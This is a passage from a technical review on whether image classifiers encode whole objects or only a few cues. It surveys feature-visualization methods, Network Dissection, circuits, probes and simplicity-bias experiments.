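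### Using averages stored in an ordinary classifier

There is better evidence about ordinary networks from Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*. Their method, DeepInversion, relies on a component of many convolutional networks called batch normalization, which rescales the activations of each channel. To do this, the network stores the mean and variance of each channel over its training images. DeepInversion starts from noise and raises the class scores for a large batch of images at once, while penalizing the batch if its own means and variances depart from the stored ones:

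R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − μ_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − σ²_l‖

The sums run over the network's layers, and μ_l and σ²_l are the stored values for layer l. The search uses no photographs and no second network.

The method used an ordinary ResNet-50 to produce recognizable objects in suitable surroundings, such as a catamaran on water and a balloon among clouds. Four other ImageNet networks assigned 80.1% to 94.4% of the images to the intended class, compared with 6.7% to 28.0% for DeepDream, an earlier method that penalizes only noisy or extreme pixels. Yin and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on 140,000 synthesized images and the original network's outputs for them. The new network classified 73.8% of real photographs correctly, compared with 77.3% for the original.

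The stored values are an image prior, but a much less informative one than a generator. They are pooled across all 1,000 classes and across positions in the picture, so they contain no information specific to balloons or about where anything goes. If a basket hangs below the balloon, that arrangement must come from the network's filters and its class unit. DeepInversion is therefore some of the strongest evidence from synthesis that ordinary classifiers encode more than scattered cues.

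These numbers do not establish whether the classifier learned whole objects. Other networks may respond to the same local features, as may have happened in the Inception test of the 2016 images, and a new network can learn from those features too. Yin and colleagues suggest that the method may reveal the classifier's discriminative features. In their images, the bears have detailed heads and the birds have the right plumage, but the backgrounds are mostly just green for grass or blue for ocean.

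Wang and Torr (2022), in *Traditional Classification Neural Networks are Good Generators*, go further and argue that ordinary classifiers "already know the data distribution". But a later survey of these methods lists theirs as using a learned prior, so it is again hard to tell what in the images comes from the classifier and what comes from the prior.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, left the network as it was and changed how the search represents a picture. They write the image I as a sum of components of different sizes:

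I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Each P_r is an r×r pixel color image, with r ranging from 1 to 224. Resizing enlarges it to 224×224, and tanh keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. The 1×1 component sets a single color for the whole picture, the small components add large soft shapes, and the 224×224 component can change any pixel independently.

The search adjusts all the components together. At each of 100 steps, it makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts them at random by up to 56 pixels, adds noise, and averages the gradients over the copies. The shifts and noise penalize patterns that work only at an exact position or with exact pixel values. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already found in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that even slight random shifts greatly improve synthesized pictures.

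The components change which pictures the search reaches first, but they do not rule out any picture, because the largest one could produce static on its own. The gradient for a coarse component is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers. Gradients that agree across neighboring pixels accumulate, so large shapes develop quickly, while opposing gradients, as in fine-grained noise, cancel. This probably explains much of the effect, although Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the method works so well.

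They demonstrated it on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. If f(I) is the embedding of the picture and u that of a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", the search maximizes the cosine of the angle between them:

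score(I) = cos( f(I), u )

An ablation removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Changing the pixels directly produced a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and an average over three CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the components of different sizes produced a natural-looking, interpretable image.

Fort and Whitaker also measured the power spectrum, which shows how much of an image's contrast lies in coarse patterns and how much in fine ones. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, and the synthesized images follow the same law. This confirms that the method avoids the excess of fine detail found in many fooling images. The match is not evidence that the images contain objects, because a random pattern of cloudy blotches can have the same spectrum.

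The reconstructions reveal more about global structure. Fort and Whitaker computed the embedding of an existing picture and searched for a new picture with a similar embedding. The embedding has only 512 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the picture, yet the new pictures preserved the main elements of the scene and their layout. The components favor large shapes but contain no information about any particular scene, so the layout must come from CLIP.

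Coherence also depended partly on the instructions. The researchers added negative weights for "multiple exposure", to keep several images from appearing on top of each other, and for "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to give higher scores to pictures with the description written in them. For national flags, they also added the phrase "cohesive single subject". CLIP evidently encodes enough for these instructions to work, but without them its score is not reliably higher for one well-formed object than for several overlapping ones. The 2016 searches similarly filled pictures with extra ostriches.

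Fort and Whitaker conclude that all discriminative models have a hidden potential for generation. Their experiments support this only for CLIP, and some CLIP models gave particularly poor results for no obvious reason. They published example pictures but no quality scores or tests with people. Training on captions also encourages CLIP to encode things that a class label leaves out, such as the setting and the relations between objects. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) found that, at the same depth, CLIP was much easier to invert than a network trained for classification, and suggested that CLIP retains more of the original image. Success with CLIP is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary ImageNet classifier encodes.

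Natural pictures are not typical of the images that CLIP matches to a caption. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) sampled images that CLIP matches to captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise. Direct Ascent Synthesis finds the rare matching images that are recognizable as bedrooms. Its results can show that CLIP encodes what a bedroom looks like, but not that an image must look like a bedroom for CLIP to match it to the caption.

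### Can synthesized images mislead?

All these methods search for an image that produces an extreme response, then treat it as a guide to what the network has learned. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which that inference fails. They added a few units to GoogLeNet, including a detector that distinguishes photographs from images being synthesized. An altered class unit still responds to photographs as before, for example to feathers, but it responds to something else during synthesis, so activation maximization produces a donut or the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every class unit this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made activation maximization produce nearly the same image for all 512 units of one layer, with no change in accuracy.

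Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. At each layer, they compared its activations for the synthesized image of a class and for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so the image for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

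They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such images. If someone knows only which images activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each, the safest prediction for a new image is halfway between the two activations, which can be wrong by up to half the range. For any such unit there is another with the same two extremes, but so different elsewhere that no method can predict both with a smaller maximum error. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. But it also applies to fooling images, since they produce extreme responses too, so a class unit's strong response to static does not determine how it responds to photographs.

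The criticism most weakens claims about what a network uses to classify images. The altered GoogLeNet did contain the *Mona Lisa*, because the researchers had put it there, and the synthesized image correctly showed it. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses the *Mona Lisa* to recognize birds. Similarly, if a search without a generator produces a whole balloon, much of the balloon's structure must have come from the network's weights, even if the network classifies photographs of balloons by other means. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploration rather than confirmation, and always in combination with real images.

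Olah and colleagues give an example of how a single synthesized image can mislead. The image for one hidden unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes, which on its own would suggest that the unit detected part of an animal. When they searched for several different images that activate the unit, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The unit mostly responded to a texture, and one of the real photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar color and texture.

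*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) tested the method on a case where the answer was already known, using a network that predicts brain activity rather than classifying images. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, repeated searches produced face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face. The result shows that the method can identify the right kind of object, but not that the details of its images are reliable.

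### Tests with people and with other networks

If a synthesized image shows what makes a unit respond, it should help people predict how the unit will respond to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that people who had seen synthesized images chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but photographs that strongly activate the unit helped more.

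*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task. Its 323 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different region, and chose the copy they thought activated a GoogLeNet unit more strongly. Those shown nine synthesized images for the unit were right about 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those shown photographs or other kinds of examples and 60% for those shown no examples. Synthesized images therefore helped people only a little in working out which part of a photograph activates a unit, and had no clear advantage over ordinary examples. The units came from layers throughout the network, and many respond only to textures or parts, so the result has little bearing on whether the class units encode whole objects.

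People can also score well on such tasks without knowing what a unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines a related protocol in which participants see images that strongly activate a unit and images that hardly activate it, then choose between two new images. In one example, a participant could answer correctly just by noticing that the unit does not respond to corn.

Some researchers have responded to the criticism with better methods. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, treat an image as a sum of waves. Their method, MACO, keeps the strength of each wave fixed at a value typical of natural images and changes only the positions of its crests, so that fine-grained noise cannot take over. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, instead require the synthesized image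 to produce activations distributed like those of real images from the class. They compared the methods on ordinary classifiers by asking CLIP to name the class in each image:

| Method | What guides the search besides the class | ResNet-50 images CLIP named correctly | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) images CLIP named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' method | General limits on fine detail | 6.7% | 1.7% |
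| MACO | Typical wave strengths in natural images | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | Averages stored in the network | 29.9% | Not applicable |
| VITAL | Activations for real images of the class | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | | 69.1% | 64.8% |

The images become easier to recognize as the search uses more information from real photographs. VITAL's success raises the same question as the 2016 generator, because its search uses real pictures of a class to determine which features the synthesized image should contain. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. CLIP's classifications are also an imperfect measure of realism. For the vision transformer, CLIP classified VITAL's images correctly more often than real photographs, although Görgün and colleagues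 say that these images do not look photographic.

They also asked 58 people to rate the images and describe them in their own words. The descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class names than the descriptions of the others. So people as well as networks can recognize the classes in these images, at least when real photographs guide the search.

But Görgün and colleagues report that every method they tested, including their own, VITAL, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. This failure would be expected if classifiers learn only a few telltale features, but the search could also be responsible. VITAL compares how often each activation value occurs in a channel and ignores where it occurs, so it never directly rewards putting the parts of an object in the right places.

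## Object and part information in hidden layers

A synthesized image depends on the search that produced it as well as on the network. Researchers can avoid this problem by running ordinary photographs through a network and recording the activations in its hidden layers, which lie between the image and the class scores. Some have worked out what individual units respond to. Others have trained probes, which are small models that predict a property such as shape from many activations at once. In networks trained only to label whole pictures, they have found a good deal of information about objects, parts and outlines, but much less about how the parts of an object fit together.

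### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network with AlexNet's design that had learned to recognize 205 types of place. Its 2.4 million training photographs were labeled by place, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", but had no labels for beds, paintings or people.

The researchers first simplified photographs that the network classified correctly. At each step they deleted the object whose removal reduced the score for the correct scene the least, and they stopped when the network misclassified the image. Of the simplified bedrooms, 87% still contained the bed, but only 28% contained a wall and 21% a window. A bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstores. The network evidently relied on particular objects to recognize a scene.

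To find out whether single units detect those objects, Zhou and colleagues tested which part of a picture each unit responds to. They chose the photographs that activated a unit most strongly and covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels in each with a random pattern. They then ran the altered photograph through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated the test, moving the square three pixels each time, which produced about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. A large change in activation meant that the unit depended on what the square had covered.

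After the last convolutional layer, the image regions that units depended on were on average 72 pixels wide in the scene network and 70 in the ImageNet version of AlexNet, although the architecture made widths of up to 195 pixels possible. A typical unit at this depth therefore depends on a bit less than a third of the picture's width, which is enough to cover a lamp in a living room but not a dog that fills the frame.

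Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then labeled the units. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the region that activated the unit. The worker described their common theme in a few words, marked the images that did not fit, and chose one of six categories, from simple elements and colors up to object parts, objects and scenes. As a quality check, each task also included three images that the unit did not respond to, and workers had to reject these before submitting. A unit counted only if more than 75% of its images fitted the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer passed.

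In the scene network, many late units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different kind. The ImageNet network had fewer units for objects and more for parts. Of its 256 late units, 15 detected dogs and several others detected dogs' legs or bodies.

The objects that the units detected were mostly those useful for identifying scenes. Zhou and colleagues counted how often each object was the best single clue to the type of scene. This count correlated at 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object, while the object's frequency in photographs correlated at only 0.54. So the scene network learned about beds largely because beds distinguish bedrooms from other places, as expected if it learns discriminative features. In a scene classifier, a bed is a local feature, much as a pair of ears is in a fox classifier. The result contradicts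 the version of the few-features hypothesis in which the features are only colors and textures, but it is not evidence that the network encodes how a bedroom is laid out. Of the 256 units, 115 detected no object. The researchers say that these units may not have finished learning, or may represent scenes by textures and parts.

### Network Dissection

Labeling units by hand is slow and depends on the workers' judgment. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labeling with images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, along with scenes, textures, materials and colors.

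For each unit k, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the picture and keeps the region above that level, M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the region that people labeled with concept c, the overlap score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. A unit that scores above 0.04 for some concept counts as a detector and is named after its highest-scoring concept.

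That threshold is low. Suppose lamps cover 2% of all pixels and the unit's region covers 0.5%. Even if the unit were active only on lamps, it would score just 0.25. It reaches 0.04 when about a fifth of its region falls on lamps, which is roughly ten times the share expected by chance but leaves four fifths on something else. Many detectors are close to the threshold. MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, published results for the third convolutional layer of one network in which 101 of 384 units pass, including "tree", "person" and "car" units that score about 0.04. The number of detectors therefore depends heavily on the threshold, although Bau and colleagues found that changing it did not alter the ranking of the networks. In a check on the last convolutional layer of a scene network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

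With 256 units and hundreds of concepts, some matches might mean little, because any mixture of the units could match a concept equally well. To test this, the researchers replaced the 256 activations with 256 random mixtures of them, which a later layer could undo exactly, so no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%, so single units match concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do. A low count of detectors is also poor evidence that a layer lacks information about objects, because the mixed layer had lost most of its detectors but still contained all the original information.

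Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network trained on 365 types of scene. They used a looser activation threshold, and a separate network, rather than people, marked the objects and parts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts.

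One of the 512 units responded to airplanes. The training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", and many pictures in those classes contain no airplane. The unit's overlap score was 9%. On ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, a simple cutoff on the unit's highest activation separated the two airplane classes from the other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The unit carries information about airplanes, but a unit that detected only a wing or a tail fin might do about as well on this test.

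### Switching units off

The overlap score and the airplane test do not show whether the network uses these units. To find out, Bau and colleagues set the output of chosen units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one type of scene from all the others.

The network recognized ski resorts with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Switching off the four most important units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered this to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while overall accuracy on the 365 classes hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes gave similar results, with an average accuracy of 53.0% when their own 20 most important units were off.

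Accuracy averaged over hundreds of classes can hide the importance of a unit that is essential for recognizing one of them, such as ski resorts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall performance than removing other units. Researchers had taken this as a reason to doubt that class-selective units matter.

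The opposite test kept only the 20 most important units for ski resorts and switched off the other 492. Accuracy for ski resorts fell only to 77.7%. This fits the weaker hypothesis that classifiers decide mostly by a few cues, although here the cues are objects such as houses and trees. The test is fairly easy, because most of the other scenes look nothing like a ski resort.

A unit that detects beds in ordinary photographs can also respond when no bed is present. Bau and colleagues added a faint adversarial perturbation to a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and the units for beds, sofas and people's heads became active where the picture contained none of these. The perturbation changed the activations of units that matter for the two classes, so having object detectors did not protect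 the network.

### The car circuit

An overlap score shows where in an image a unit responds, but not what makes it respond. A "car" unit might need a whole car, or just shiny metal. The weights leading into the unit can help distinguish these cases, because they determine which earlier features raise its activation and where those features have to be.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied these weights in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. They call a group of features and the weights between them a circuit. In a convolutional layer, the activation of a unit at position p is

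a(p) = max( 0, b + Σ_k Σ_d w_k(d) · a_k(p + d) )

Here k runs over the units of the previous layer, d runs over the positions in a small window around p, often 5 by 5, and b is a constant. Each earlier unit k has its own grid of weights, w_k. A positive weight in the bottom row means that the later unit responds more strongly when unit k is active below the center of the window, and a negative weight means that it responds less. If we know what feature unit k detects, we can use its grid to see where in the window that feature strengthens the later unit's response.

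One unit in the middle of the network responds to cars. It receives input from earlier units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights for the window detector are higher at the top of its receptive field, and its weights for the wheel detector are higher at the bottom. When a car seen from the side is at the center of the field, its windows and wheels both fall on positive weights, and the weighted sum is large. If someone cut up the picture and put the wheels above the windows, the sum would be smaller because the same parts would fall where their weights are lower.

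Training produced weights that depend on where a car's wheels are, although the ImageNet labels don't include that information. A unit that only checked for car parts could use grids with the same weight at every position, so the position-dependent weights are direct evidence against the few-features hypothesis. Researchers read this arrangement from the classifier's own weights, so it could not have come from an image prior or generator.

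The circuit encodes only a rough arrangement, however. The formula adds up contributions, so each additional wheel in a favored position raises the activation further. With the weights described here, a long row of wheels under a long row of windows could activate the unit more strongly than a real car does. So the circuit does not appear to encode how many wheels or windows a car has. A network with units like this should be more confident in images with repeated parts, as Nguyen and colleagues found AlexNet was in 2015.

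The reading also depends on having identified the earlier units correctly. Olah and colleagues support their identification of simple features in seven ways, such as testing a curve detector on artificial curves drawn at many angles and writing a set of weights by hand that behaves much like the learned one. They have applied fewer of these checks to complex units, and they acknowledge that it is often hard to tell an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object. The displayed weights are also simplified, because the researchers multiplied two successive sets of weights together and ignored a threshold between them.

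A second circuit detects dogs' heads and spans four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other. Later units combine the two and respond to heads facing either way. Some units along the pathways detect a head with a neck, and respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues point out that looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler. They were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more elaborate solution.

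Some evidence suggests that the network uses this circuit. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides from a 2020 conference talk, reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right. If the network recognized animals by their fur alone, the direction they faced should not have mattered.

It is hard to say how common such circuits are. By the time of the talk, the team believed it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons well, with the best coverage in the early layers. It had also found curve detectors and a few other simple features in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but *Zoom In* calls its evidence that the same features and circuits recur in different networks "anecdotal". The paper does not show the car circuit in any other network. Cars may also be an easy case, because the wheels are below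 the windows in almost every photograph. The car circuit refutes the claim that classifiers learn nothing about arrangement, but it does not show that InceptionV1 has learned the arrangement of a jaguar's legs, or that most of its 1,000 classes have a similar circuit.

### Units that respond to several things

In the layer after the car unit, the network spreads information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units. Dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish a unit's response to one from its response to the other. Another unit responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

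Units that respond to more than one feature are a problem for methods that study one unit at a time. Network Dissection gives each unit a single name and leaves out whatever else activates it. Switching a unit off removes all of its features together, so the test can't show which one caused a drop in accuracy.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the activations h of a layer into a much longer list of numbers z and then reconstructs h from it:

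z = ReLU( W_e (h − b) )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps most of the numbers in z at zero for any one input, which encourages each number to stand for a single feature. Researchers first used the method widely on language models and recently extended it to vision. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied it to image encoders, image generators and models that combine pictures with text, and showed that changing the features can steer the pictures a generator produces.

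*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that the features in vision transformers often correspond to object parts and textures. But it warns against naming a feature after the image patches that activate it most, because a transformer combines information from all the patches and the cause of the activation may be elsewhere in the picture. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis that researchers must test by changing the feature and observing what the model does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft classifier, also stresses such interventions.

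Even a correct list of a network's part and texture features would not show whether the network also encodes global structure. If a network encodes wheels, windows and fur, the list would be the same whether or not the network also encodes where the wheels go.

### Reading shape from texture-biased networks

A probe can combine all the activations in a layer, so it can find information that no single unit carries. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) probed AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet, using cue-conflict images. These images have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify them by texture.

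The researchers froze each network and trained two linear probes on its activations, one to identify the shape in each picture and the other to identify the texture. A linear probe can only multiply activations by weights and add them up. There were 16 shape classes and 16 texture classes, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time on either task.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, read by a probe from the last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 66.2% |
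| Texture, read by a probe from the last convolutional layer | 65.6% | 80.9% |
| Network's own answer matches the shape | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Network's own answer matches the texture | 32.1% | 44.9% |

AlexNet encodes shape but makes little use of it when classifying images. A probe of its hidden layers could identify shape more accurately than texture, even though the network's own answers matched the texture more often. Shape became harder to decode in the layers after the last convolution, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove it.

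Hermann and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify shape from small local details, such as the edge of a blade. They used a BagNet, a network that classifies patches of 17 by 17 pixels separately and ignores how they are arranged. When they trained it directly on the cue-conflict images, it learned shape less well than texture, while AlexNet and ResNet-50 had no such difficulty with shape. The researchers conclude that the shape task requires global features.

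This control also does not exclude the possibility that the layer contains the information needed to work out a shape, but the probe is what combines it. The last convolutional layer still has separate activations for each region of the picture. A linear probe can give an edge at the top left one weight and an edge at the bottom right another, and so learn the outline of a knife from units that each detect only a local edge. The test images may have made this easier. The researchers reserved one example of each shape and one of each texture for testing, and since the test set contained about 40% of the images, most test images probably showed a familiar outline with a new texture.

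### Recovering the outlines of objects

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) asked how much of an object's outline they could recover from a classifier. They defined shape as the object's silhouette, regardless of its class.

They first estimated how many units encode shape and how many encode texture. For shape, they used pairs of pictures made from the same photograph with two different textures, and measured how strongly each unit's activations for the two pictures correlated. A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to both. For texture, they used pictures of different objects with the same texture. Of the 2,048 dimensions in the final stage of ResNet-50, they assigned 349 to shape and 692 to texture.

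The method also assigned 276 dimensions to shape in a BagNet that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot encode a silhouette. Two versions of a photograph share local edges as well as outlines, and the method evidently counts both. ResNet-50 has 73 more shape dimensions than this BagNet, and that difference is a better guide than its total to how much it encodes beyond local edges.

In a second, more direct experiment, Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 and trained a small read-out network of three convolutional layers to mark the pixels that belong to an object. They trained a second read-out network to also label each of those pixels with its object class. For comparison, they repeated this on a ResNet with random weights and on one that they trained together with the read-out network for this task. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from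 0 to 100.

| ResNet-50 | Object or background | Class of object at each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained to classify ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained for the task itself | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The random network is an important control because it shows how well the read-out network can do without ImageNet training, which for outlines is fairly well. Even so, the ImageNet classifier's performance is about 90% of the way from that of the random network to that of the network trained for the task. The classifier's training never involved outlines, and a list of cues for each class would not need them.

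But a network could also locate a dog by marking every place where it detects fur. Two results suggest that texture contributes to these masks. When Islam and colleagues replaced the textures in the test pictures, the ImageNet network's scores fell to 45.7 for outlines and 8.5 for classes. The pictures' unfamiliar look may explain part of this drop, but a ResNet trained on such pictures still scored 60.3 and 26.4. The researchers also trained read-out networks on only the most shape-specific or only the most texture-specific units. For the ImageNet network, the texture units gave better masks.

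The masks are therefore good evidence that an ordinary classifier encodes where an object is and roughly how far it extends. They are weaker evidence that it encodes the object's structure, because a silhouette does not mark which part of a dog is the head, and a read-out network can build a silhouette from many local decisions about whether a patch looks like part of a dog.

### Which patches belong together

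If a picture shows two overlapping deer, a network that represents each as a whole has to keep track of which legs belong to which animal. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe for whether two patches belong to the same object. If x and y are a transformer's activations for the two patches, the probe computes

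P(same object) = σ( xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b )

where σ turns any number into a probability and training fits the small matrices W₁ and W₂. The probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, much as a transformer does when it decides how much one patch should influence another.

In the test photographs, 72.6% of the pairs belonged to different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be 72.6% accurate. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same picture. It reached 84.2% on a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, 82.9% on CLIP, and only 76.3% on MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches. All these networks cut pictures into patches in a similar way, so MAE's low score indicates that the information depends on what a network has learned, not simply on its design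 or on the probe.

The ImageNet transformer matters most for the dispute about classifiers. On this model, the probe made about 42% fewer errors than always answering "different" would. It did best less than halfway through the network, so the information was harder to read in later layers, as shape was in Hermann and colleagues' experiment.

Knowing the class of each patch would be enough to tell a deer from a tree, but not one deer from another. Li and colleagues therefore built a second probe for DINOv2 that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes. It did worse than the probe that compared patches directly, which suggests that the activations also distinguish objects of the same class. When they removed the same-object signal from the activations, performance on other tasks got worse. This is evidence that later computation uses the signal, which probe accuracy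 cannot establish.

The signal has a short range. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that the probability that the probe assigns two patches to the same object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, then levels off above zero. The range is the same for large and small objects, so the probe is less likely to group patches at opposite ends of a large object. A weaker part of the signal does not fall with distance, but it depends on the object's class, so the probe is more likely to group patches from two separate dogs than patches from a dog and a chair. The same pattern appears in CLIP.

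The probe may therefore mostly detect whether neighboring patches look continuous, along with some information about class. A network could have both kinds of information without encoding that a large animal's head and tail belong to the same body. The paper does not identify the cause, but proposes to test it by altering a transformer's information about each patch's position.

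## Experiments with planted cues: features learned and features used

In ordinary photographs, several cues usually point to the same class. Ducks, for example, have broad bills and tend to appear on water. A probe can find information about bills in a network's hidden layers, but it can't show whether training would have produced that information if water had perfectly predicted the label. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they control the cues and how reliably each one predicts the label. After training, they break the link between one cue and the label to see whether the network's answers change, and they probe the hidden layers for cues that the answers don't depend on. If the few-features hypothesis is right, a network trained with two cues that each identify the class should learn one and have no information about the other in its hidden layers.

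### Networks that use only the simplest cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by stacking two small pictures. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half identifies the class. Telling 0 from 1 is much easier than telling cars from trucks, but GoogLeNet still classified 95.4% of the vehicles correctly after training on them alone.

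The researchers trained four kinds of convolutional network on 50,000 of the stacked images. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that this half no longer predicted the label. With random digits, the networks did no better than guessing. With random vehicles, their accuracy stayed the same and their output scores hardly changed. The networks therefore gave a 0 above a truck about the same score as a 0 above a car. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the experiment with a small vision transformer, which scored 48.05% with random digits and 99.85% with random vehicles.

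Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions, and Shah and colleagues call this case extreme. To define "simple" precisely, they also built datasets in which each example is a list of numbers. Each number is a cue, and the fewer thresholds it takes to separate the classes, the simpler the cue. A linear cue takes one threshold, because the number is positive in one class and negative in the other. A five-band cue takes four, because the classes alternate in five bands along the number line. Networks trained on one linear cue and 249 five-band cues used only the linear one, although they could learn the others perfectly when the researchers removed it.

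The preference can lower accuracy. In another dataset, the linear cue could predict the correct label for only 95% of examples, while each of several seven-band cues could predict it for all of them. The networks still used only the linear cue and got about 95% of the test examples right.

Shah and colleagues also proved a result for a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs each have d numbers. The first number is a linear cue, the second is a three-band cue and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the linear cue are roughly √d times larger than those on the three-band cue, which barely move from their random starting values, so the hidden units learn almost nothing about the harder cue. The experiments with digits and vehicles measured only the output, so they don't rule out that a deeper network encodes the vehicle but gives it no weight in the answer.

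### One network may learn only some of the cues

A different argument for the hypothesis applies when the cues are equally easy. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) begin by observing that people can recognize a car by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs show all of these, but one taken from the front may hide the wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li call such data multi-view.

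Their reasoning is easiest to follow with two cues. Suppose that 80% of car photographs show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels and 10% show only headlights. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The random starting weights happen to favor one cue, say wheels, and the network learns it first.
2. The network now classifies 90% of the cars correctly. Each training image raises the score of its correct class with a force proportional to 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the network's confidence in that class. At 99% confidence, the force is only 0.01. The many photographs that show both cues therefore almost stop affecting the weights before the network has learned about headlights.
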